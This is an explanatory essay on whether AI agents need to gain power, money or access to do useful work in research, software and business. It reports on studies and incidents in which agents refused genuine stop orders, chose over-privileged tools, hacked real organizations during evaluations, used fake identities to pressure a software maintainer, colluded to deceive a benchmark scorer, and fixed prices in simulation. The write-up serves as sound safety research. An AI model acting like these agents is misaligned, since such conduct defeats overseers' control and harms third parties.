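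Less reassuringly, agents sought power in 8.7% of the jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those they finished in five turns or fewer. This fits the theoretical prediction that an agent has more to gain from extra resources when a task is hard, although Azarm and colleagues suspect that some of Gemini's apparent power-seeking was confusion. The agents also often refused a genuine order to stop. Partway through, the researchers sent a security alert with a valid code, telling the agent to abandon its task. Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Both explained that the message might be fake. A company would want its agent to be suspicious of impostors, but an agent that keeps working after a real order to stop has retained power, whatever its reason. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, so the low rates of power-seeking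 do not include them.

The judge in *SysAdmin* also ignored unneeded use of administrator rights where this is standard practice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) counted such use. The researchers wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools, and checked that any one of the tools could finish the task. Three tools were ordinary and three had much broader authority. For example, to change an employee's manager, an agent could use the normal personnel system or overwrite the employee database directly. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a dropped connection.

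Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried all the ordinary ones. The rates ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. No scenario required the extra authority, and the agents took it because it offered a way around an obstacle.

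In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models, for a total of 27,456 runs, and also recorded how often the agents finished the task. The first call to each ordinary tool failed and the second succeeded, while the powerful tools always worked. One condition used a plain prompt. In another, the prompt told the agents to use the least authority necessary, and each tool's description ended with a label giving its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. The table shows the five larger models.

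| Model | Used a powerful tool, plain prompt | Used a powerful tool, instruction and labels | Finished the task, plain prompt | Finished the task, instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 92.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

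All five models used powerful tools less often. Three of them finished more tasks and two finished about five percentage points fewer, so doing so did not consistently lower completion rates. Labels without the instruction reduced the use of powerful tools much less. Qwen3.5-397B typically tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although a second attempt with any ordinary tool would have worked.

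Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overreached, but in most scenarios it tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got three errors, and stopped to report the failure. A company that saw only the completion rate might conclude that the agent needed more authority, when it needed to retry the ordinary tools.

### Agents that mistook the limits of a task

Part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's high power-seeking score in *SysAdmin* came from a misunderstanding. The model could see the names of later jobs in its instructions, and after finishing one job it would guess from the next one's name what to do and start without waiting for anyone to assign it.

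In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), six models received the same request in settings where they had authority to carry it out and in settings where they did not. They completed 89.5% of the authorized requests and caused harm in 3.8% of the unauthorized ones. On a set of 27 tasks, they took a restricted action about 10% of the time. They did so about seven percentage points more often when evidence about their authority was missing than when the evidence showed they had none. The test covered recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. So even current agents sometimes assume a limit does not exist when an employer fails to mention it.

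Claude models have done something similar outside a laboratory. In July 2026 their developer, Anthropic, reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations, three in total. In each test, the model's task was to find a piece of secret data in a fictional company's network. The prompt said there was no internet connection, but there was one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

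In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked a real one with the same name. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5, a more capable Claude model, put harmful code on the public internet, where it ran on 15 real systems. This gave the agent a security company's credentials, which it used to get further into that company's systems. Before it could do this, it needed an online account, which required an email address. It thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, and it tried and failed to find money for one. The search for money is the kind of step that instrumental convergence predicts. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a company's application. The tasks did not require any of this access, and it brought the agents no closer to finishing,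 because the secret data was never on these systems.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. This false information explains how the attacks began better than why they continued. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the company's systems were real, but it never stopped. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the code on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the internal model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope.

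### Hard and impossible tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) lists 19 actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester announced further cases the same day.

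In the most serious sequence, an agent used false identities it had created to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm. The agent was trying to gain influence over other people's software as a way to solve the challenge. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt had made the challenge appear to the agent to have no solution within its scope. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behavior, because in some runs an agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the task did not require the extra power in those runs.

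One agent also left behind accounts and files, with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. These resources count as retained power because they remained usable after the first agent's run ended. AISI says it saw few such events, under unusual conditions, and cannot yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download the tools they needed, and did not foresee that they would use it to act against real people. It is now building finer network controls into these tests, and its staff will have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The challenge may have needed some internet access, but much less than the agents had.

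The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

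METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce answers that would pass. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to deceive it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check into the scorer, so most of this effort, including the attack, was unnecessary even for cheating.

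The agents were wrong about the scorer, but METR describes them recognizing that the attack was out of scope and joining it anyway. They also gained allies, which count as power in the sense used here. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information, and the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. METR's account is limited because the investigators had to hand much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long records to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

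These runs can't show that a task needs power, because the tasks were impossible and more access could change only the score. They are better evidence for the critics' weaker claim that an agent which cares a lot about succeeding will look for more power when ordinary means fail. A research agent looking for a cure would face many failures and might not know which ones meant the approach was hopeless. Still, only a small minority of OpenAI's agents joined the group, and 112 of AISI's 122 runs involved no action outside the scope of the test.

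### Experiments that cap permissions

Researchers can test whether a task requires some form of access by removing the access and seeing whether the agent still succeeds. Few experiments do this, and most of those limit permissions rather than money or computing time. *Aletheia* (2026) describes the cleanest design, for agents that write software. A tool runs the agent once with every permission that its rules request, then once more for each permission with only that permission removed. The agent may change its plan when a step is blocked, and the run still counts as a success if the finished software works. A permission is necessary only if the agent can't produce correct work without it. Using the same design in businesses or laboratories would test the critics' claim directly.

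*SkillScope* (2026) compares two ways of limiting agent skills, which are packages of instructions that equip an agent for a kind of work. It identifies 249 tasks in which a skill led the agent to take actions beyond what the task called for. Deleting those actions from the skills substantially damaged legitimate work. When the agent could still take them if the current task authorized and required them, all 249 tasks remained possible, and the number of excessive actions fell from 472 to 54. A fixed ban does more damage to legitimate work than a limit that depends on the task, because an action that is excessive for one task can be essential for another.

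Setting a separate limit for each task requires predicting what the task will need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how often automated predictions are wrong. The study used written requests from a fictional company, each paired with the minimum permissions it required from a set of 15. A model read each request and granted permissions before any work began. On 100 test requests, a small model trained for this purpose withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, did so in 11. Neither met Noyan's standard for practical use, which allowed such errors in fewer than 10% of tasks and also required high precision in the permissions granted.

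The limits also removed much unneeded access. Restricting each department to the permissions its role might need cut the total by 28%, with riskier permissions weighted more heavily, and adding the trained model's predictions cut it by 84%. But Noyan worked from the lists and did not run any agents, so the study doesn't show how many of the 21 requests would have failed. Some agents might have asked a person for the missing permission, and others might have found another way to do the task. Any failures would also have come from wrongly predicting which permissions a task needed, since the study defined every request as one that could be carried out with the permissions on its list.

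Limits may reduce agents' usefulness more as work becomes more complicated. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated a related restriction, which controls where sensitive data can go after an agent has read it. The simulation generated 500 random tasks of each size, from 4 to 20 connected tool calls, and divided the work among five agents. When the agents' connections did not match the structure of the task, the restriction reduced their usefulness by more than the task required, and this extra loss grew with the number of connected calls. The simulation contained no language models, but it suggests that some of the usefulness lost to a limit depends on how designers divide the work, which they can change.

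The training method in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) is the closest thing to a power penalty in these experiments. Tu and Tu trained a small language model on 1,500 synthetic tasks, such as finding a fault in a program or copying a record from one service to another. The reward gave 0.60 for success and 0.20 for gathering enough evidence, and subtracted 0.20 times a measure of excess authority. Other terms penalized attempts to take blocked actions and rewarded the agent for asking a person when appropriate.

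The measure of authority has six parts:

- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading secrets
- affecting a wide area
- leaving something behind that lasts longer than the operation

For each task, Tu and Tu specified how much of each was sufficient and penalized the agent only for the amount above that level. An agent whose task was to copy a record could therefore write to the database without penalty. Turner's formula instead compares the agent's abilities with what they would have been if it had done nothing, regardless of what the task requires.

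In 2,896 runs of 500 new tasks, the trained model exceeded its authority 0.79% of the time, compared with 4.56% before training. It finished the task without a violation in 98.5% of runs, up from 64.4%. On 200 tasks of types not seen in training, it finished without a violation in all 1,020 runs. Training rewarded success as well as restraint, so these figures don't show how much the penalty alone reduced task success. The researchers trained the model three times and chose the best version for the full test. In a smaller check, that version finished safely in about 98% of runs and the other two in about 86%.

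The result is still the clearest example of an agent that learned to avoid excess authority while becoming better at its work. It depended on researchers being able to specify in advance how much authority each task required, which they could do exactly for copying a record. In the research programs that Soares described, each result determines the next experiment, so the people who set the limit would have to keep revising it.

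## Research, mathematics and software

Some valuable work produces only information, such as a proof, a computer program or the design of a drug. An AI can hand over the result without owning anything, so this work should be the easiest to do without gaining power. But ordinary methods often fail in research, and extra resources help most in those cases. Mathematics is a good field for measuring how much those resources help, because a computer can check the answer and every attempt costs money.

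### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogs. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from those still open in August 2026 that he thought were especially interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

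GPT-6 Astra, in a version OpenAI had not yet released, settled two of the 68, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models settled none. Adamczewski, who works at the research institute Epoch AI, and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. These extra runs were not systematic, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. Counting every attempt, Astra settled five:

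| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first round cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, at about $10,000 each including the failed attempts. Later attempts brought the total to over $220,000 and produced three more solutions, at about $67,000 each. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600 in total, about 2% of the money, and most of the rest went on attempts that failed. Astra solved none of 56 other conjectures in 172 attempts. If its average chance of success had been even 2% per attempt, the probability of 172 failures in a row would have been only about 3%.

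More money did help, as the critics would expect. Three of the five conjectures were never settled for less than $300. But the money paid for more and longer attempts, and the researchers decided when to spend it. A tool showed the agent its remaining budget, and the agent had no way to earn more. The researchers' control over spending was imperfect because OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so they metered its use at an older model's rates. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. The researchers later corrected the scores, and Astra lost credit for a $405 disproof of conjecture 1 that it had found in the first round.

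The agent had full use of one isolated computer with no network connection. It had Lean, algebra software and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, and only its Lean code went to a second isolated computer for checking. Because it was given these tools in advance, the agent did not need internet access, which AISI's hacking agents had misused.

Isolation might still have hurt the agent's performance, since its library of papers stopped at 2022. Some evidence comes from a comparison of several kinds of agent on another set of open conjectures, whose importance is uncertain. Neither the library nor a setup that let the agent delegate to subagents and keep notes made it more accurate than a basic agent. Nobody has run that comparison on Bloom's harder problems.

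Astra disproved a conjecture for $47, whereas the theorem prover Minsky imagined turned the planet into computers. The agent had no authority over anyone, and its product was a file of code. On the harder conjectures, where more money might have helped, people had to be willing to refuse to spend more, and the agent had to run on a computer where it could not get around their refusal.

### A better model and a larger pile of proofs

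On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, on 372 mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372, and special cases of another 27%. Each result took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI posed about eleven problems for each one with a published result, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is a modest research budget, no larger in order of magnitude than Epoch paid for its first two solutions.

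Some of the results settled conjectures on Bloom's list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the list, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's release. Astra had solved five for $220,000. A better model therefore seems to have achieved more than a much larger budget for the older one, although OpenAI has not published its failures and the comparison is loose. Building a better model also takes a great deal of computing power, but the company buys and controls it.

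People who can check a proof can use it without trusting the AI that wrote it. If they can't, they have to rely on the AI being right, which can give it power, and that dependence can outlast the task. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised 14 others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Of the 719 that remained, 300, or about 42%, had main results with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check (Signal Desk, *‘Pure insanity’*, 2026). The share is lower when counted by problem, at 127 of 372, or about 34% (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). The figure reported at the end of November was still 42% (Infobae, *OpenAI publica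 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

People still have to do some checking when a proof is written in Lean, because the computer confirms only the statement that someone typed in. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two. The paper is 166 pages long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it was very hard to extract any understanding from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

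Formal checking also takes resources. An earlier OpenAI proof about an Erdős problem was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library. Astra may have failed some problems at $300 because it could not formally write out an argument it had already found. A principal who wants verifiable answers may have to give the AI a larger budget than one who accepts them on trust.

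The Navier–Stokes result also set off a dispute over who controlled the data. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then devoted about $15 million of computing power to finding a solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports the allegations and OpenAI's denial. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. The dispute is about what the company did with its access to other people's work, and nobody has accused the model of obtaining anything for itself.

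OpenAI also decides whether to publish its models' results. In October it said its model had proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. A penalty on the AI's own power would not change this, because the power belongs to OpenAI.

### Porting half a million lines of code

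Software differs from mathematics in that people run the product, often on millions of machines. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and includes many of the tools JavaScript developers use. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and later decided to try moving it to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite.

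Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, in four groups of 16, each group with its own working copy of the project. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how they converted 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in about two days. The agents could save their changes and send them to the shared project, but Sumner barred them from running Cargo, Rust's build tool, or any other slow command. Each set of changes went through two reviews meant to find faults.

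Nothing compiled at the end of the two days, and Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours. This required the compiler's output, whether Claude ran the compiler itself or someone passed the errors along. The agents could therefore do without Cargo while translating the code, but not while making it work. Testing the whole job without permission to use Cargo would have shown that the permission was necessary, but granting it for the whole job would have given the agents more access than they needed during translation.

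None of this required the agents to own anything, and people still decided whether to use their work. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, a personal blog post, quotes Sumner telling critics on May 5 that there was a "very high chance" all the code would be thrown out. The post dates the merge to nine days later.

In practice, Sumner had less control over the details. The agents converted more than 11,000 lines an hour, faster than any engineer can read. He could run Bun's tests on the whole program and discard it if it failed, but he had to rely on the reviews for most individual lines. That is reasonable when translating a program, because the old version already defines the correct behavior, but it would work less well for a new program with no original to compare it with.

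### Laboratories

An experiment in chemistry or biology needs materials, instruments and often a person to carry it out. Suppose an AI is looking for a new antibiotic in a university laboratory and expects to need 200 experiments, each chosen based on the results of the last. If a scientist takes half a day to approve each one, approval alone adds 100 days. She could instead approve rules in advance, for example that the AI may test any compound from a list of 500, must not use dangerous microbes and may spend no more than $50,000 in total. The AI could then choose each experiment without waiting for her.

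These rules give the AI some authority over the laboratory, as we would expect from Soares's argument about unpredictable research. The university still controls the laboratory, because it owns the freezer and the instruments, its staff place the orders, and the scientist can end the program on any day. It is more likely to lose control of the data than of anything else. If the AI's own notes are the only intelligible record of why it tried compound 140 after compound 139, the university can't easily hand the work to someone else, even though it owns every sample. An ordinary laboratory notebook, kept where the staff can read it, would prevent most of this problem.

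### Where information is not the whole product

Research on people fits this pattern less easily because it depends on their cooperation. Patients must consent to a drug trial, and some will want to leave partway through. An AI that recruits them, sets their doses and answers their complaints has influence over people who may be frightened and ill, and it has an incentive to keep them enrolled. But the AI doesn't need this influence, because a hospital can have its doctors do those jobs while the AI designs the study and analyzes the results. The trial will probably cost more that way.

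An AI given a large amount of computing power for research could also use it to run copies of itself or attack other systems. Epoch's $220,000 paid for about 200 separate attempts, each of which ended, so no single agent ever had much computing power. A research program that needs one long run can't be divided that way, and the AI would have the machines for as long as the run lasted. Isolation helps, as it did in Epoch's test, but a mistake in the isolation does more harm when the allocation is larger.

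Work on AI itself is the clearest exception. Many programmers use Claude through Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Sumner says that Claude Code versions since June 17 have used the Rust port of Bun. Willison (2026), a software developer, supports this claim, having found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy. Claude has therefore rewritten part of the software through which it acts. The gain in this case was trivial, since Claude Code starts about 10% faster on Linux and Sumner says barely anyone noticed.

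An AI could improve the code that trains it, or write a better tool for controlling other computers, then hand over the result without keeping any passwords or property. Later copies of it would still be more capable because people had adopted its work. A penalty for gaining power that measured only the present agent's power would miss this gain, just as it would miss a helper the agent had built. If the penalty also counted the power of later copies, it would increase the better the AI did the job.

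## Running a business

An AI running a business has to hold money from one day to the next, sign contracts, hire people and compete for customers, whereas an AI that proves a theorem can be switched off once the proof is finished. This makes running a business the hardest everyday case for defenders of a power penalty. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, have had AIs run real shops. Most of the evidence comes from these two companies, which both benefit from the publicity.

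### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The instructions told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions Anthropic published have a placeholder instead of the starting balance.

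Claudius decided on its own what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. It could not pay suppliers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler. The shop needed no lease because it was in Anthropic's office.

The shop lost money, mostly through bad decisions. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. More authority would not have corrected any of these mistakes, and control over payments might have increased its losses.

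In a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. They still gave it no means of payment, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, while the business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them.

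This is a small counterexample to the claim that an AI must control the money to run a shop profitably. It is weak evidence about business in general because the models and tools improved at the same time, the customers were mostly Anthropic's employees, and people delivered the goods and stepped in when deals went wrong.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. Neither objected to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

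Claudius sometimes exceeded its authority. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee $10 an hour to be its security officer. It had no right to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. In another case, staff were voting on a name for the AI boss. An employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole group of colleagues had backed one suggestion, then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had made the suggestion. Claudius seems to have confused naming the boss with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the trial had to take control back. Claudius gained nothing from this, but its mistake nearly gave someone else authority over the shop. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that when Claudius ran a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away snacks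 and a PlayStation 5.

### Shops with an AI manager

By August 2025, Andon Labs had AI agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts the machines' total sales at just over $14,000. The next trial was much larger. On April 1, 2026, an agent named Luna, built on Claude models, opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, games and other goods. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card.

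Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and plans the staff's shifts, and it has access to the shop's banking, email, accounts and security cameras. It interviewed about 20 job applicants. It also hired painters, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so people arrange the wages if Luna cancels a shift. Software checks Luna's behavior against its instructions and alerts Andon Labs to violations.

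After about five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue and the cost of the AI, which Andon Labs pays to Anthropic, at about $20,000 each. The real loss is probably larger than the fall in the budget. If the revenue went back into the budget, the shop spent just under $60,000. Five months' rent and the AI come to $57,500, which would leave only about $2,500 for stock, wages and painters, so Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs separately.

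Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Its revenue over five months was $20,000, or about $130 a day. Pricing may be part of the problem, since the shop charges $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

Luna was also a lax manager. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the decision. Andon Labs has also intervened several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

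The company's second shop is a café in Stockholm, where an agent named Mona does almost everything except make and serve the coffee. Andon Labs signed this lease too. The café earned 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, but Mona also emailed city regulators in the names of two employees. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that sales had passed $5,700 and that less than $5,000 of the original budget was left. Mona's purchases included 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

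By November the café still had no profit. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because some of it went to waste. Customers who came in for lunch were leaving without buying anything.

The four questions give similar answers for all of these shops:

| | Project Vend | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
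| Money, and who sets the limit | Shop balance; people approved purchases | $100,000 and a card from Andon Labs | A fixed starting budget |
| Access | Prices, customer messages, web search; later a browser and customer records | Bank, email, accounts, cameras | Ordering, hiring, email |
| Authority over people and contracts | None over staff | Chooses staff, hours and contractors; Andon Labs is the employer and tenant | Chooses staff and stock; Andon Labs is the tenant |
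| What the AI could keep | Its notes | Its notes and business contacts | Its notes and business contacts |

The operators have also replaced the models behind their managers. Claudius went from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and Mona went from a Google model to an OpenAI one, with no reported resistance. This is useful evidence on the last question, although a model this forgetful would probably have struggled to keep control of a shop even if it had tried.

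bzh.life reports that Luna applied for credit, so its budget is less firmly fixed than it looks. A loan would have let Luna spend more without Andon Labs deciding to provide the money, and the company would presumably have owed the debt. The owner of such a shop should probably keep borrowing decisions for itself.

### Who gets the profit and who makes the decisions

Luna operates Andon Market but doesn't own it, although it told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market." The shop belongs to Vendings and Stuff, a company that Andon Labs owns, so any profit would go to Andon Labs. Luna itself gains discretion over the shop's money and staff.

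A business's profit and the amount of money its AI manager controls can change independently. Luna had the most money to spend on its first day, before it had sold anything. If the shop made $6,000 next year, Andon Labs could withdraw it all, and Luna would have no more to spend than before. If Andon Labs left the money in the business, Luna would have $6,000 more to spend but still no claim on the profit.

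It is unclear how much discretion Luna really has. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, describes the company's shops as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). But people at Andon Labs prompted the review that led to the dismissal, and a worker at the shop told Pirate Wires that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. Luna seems to have much more real authority over stock and prices, where its mistakes have stayed in place for months, than over people.

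### Simulated competition

Andon Labs also runs simulations, where mistakes have no real consequences. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. The agent controls no real money and keeps nothing afterward. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its average year-end balance over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

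In August 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing simulated vending machines on the same busy street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate, though the comparison is rough because the models were competing.

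A price agreement gives sellers influence over a market, so this result gives some support to the weaker claim that the most profitable plan gains power. Petersson also says that more ruthless models made more profit in tests. But a business can sell drinks without a price agreement, and a real agreement would expose the owner to prosecution. An owner who forbids such agreements loses some profit but can still have a working business.

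### When the firm grows

All the real shops so far have been small, and Luna's budget has shrunk. A successful business would be a much harder test of the penalty, because its manager would control more and more resources as the firm reinvested its profits.

Suppose an AI manages a firm with $10,000, and the owner can dismiss it at any time. The firm earns 25% a year and the owner leaves all the profit in the business, so it reaches $1 million after about 21 years. Its yearly profit rises from $2,500 to $250,000, a gain of $247,500. Suppose the AI's score for growing the firm is this extra profit minus c times the power the AI gains, measured in dollars, with c set at 0.5. The score then depends on what counts as the AI's power.

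| What counts as power | Firm with $10,000 | Firm with $1 million | Power gained | Score for growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the money the AI directs | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 | −247,500 |
| What it could divert in three days, if it can spend 5% of the firm's money a day | $1,500 | $150,000 | $148,500 | 173,250 |
| What it could divert in three days, if it can spend $1,000 a day | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 | 247,500 |
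| What it keeps if it is dismissed after obeying every rule | $0 | $0 | $0 | 247,500 |

Under the measure in the top row, the penalty for growth is so large that the AI does better by keeping the firm small. This measure overstates the AI's power, since money that it can spend only on stock for the shop is of little use for other goals. The measure in the bottom row understates the AI's power, because an AI that expected to be dismissed could send the money elsewhere first. The right to dismiss a manager protects the owner only if the owner notices the problem before the money is gone. The three days in the middle rows represent the time the owner takes to notice.

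Growth usually gives the AI more power while it holds the job, but how much depends more on the spending limit and the speed of the checks than on the size of the firm. A fixed limit takes some human attention. If the large firm buys $1 million of stock a year in orders of $5,000, someone has to approve 200 orders, or fewer than one per working day. A limit on total daily spending would be much more of a burden for a firm that makes thousands of small, urgent purchases.

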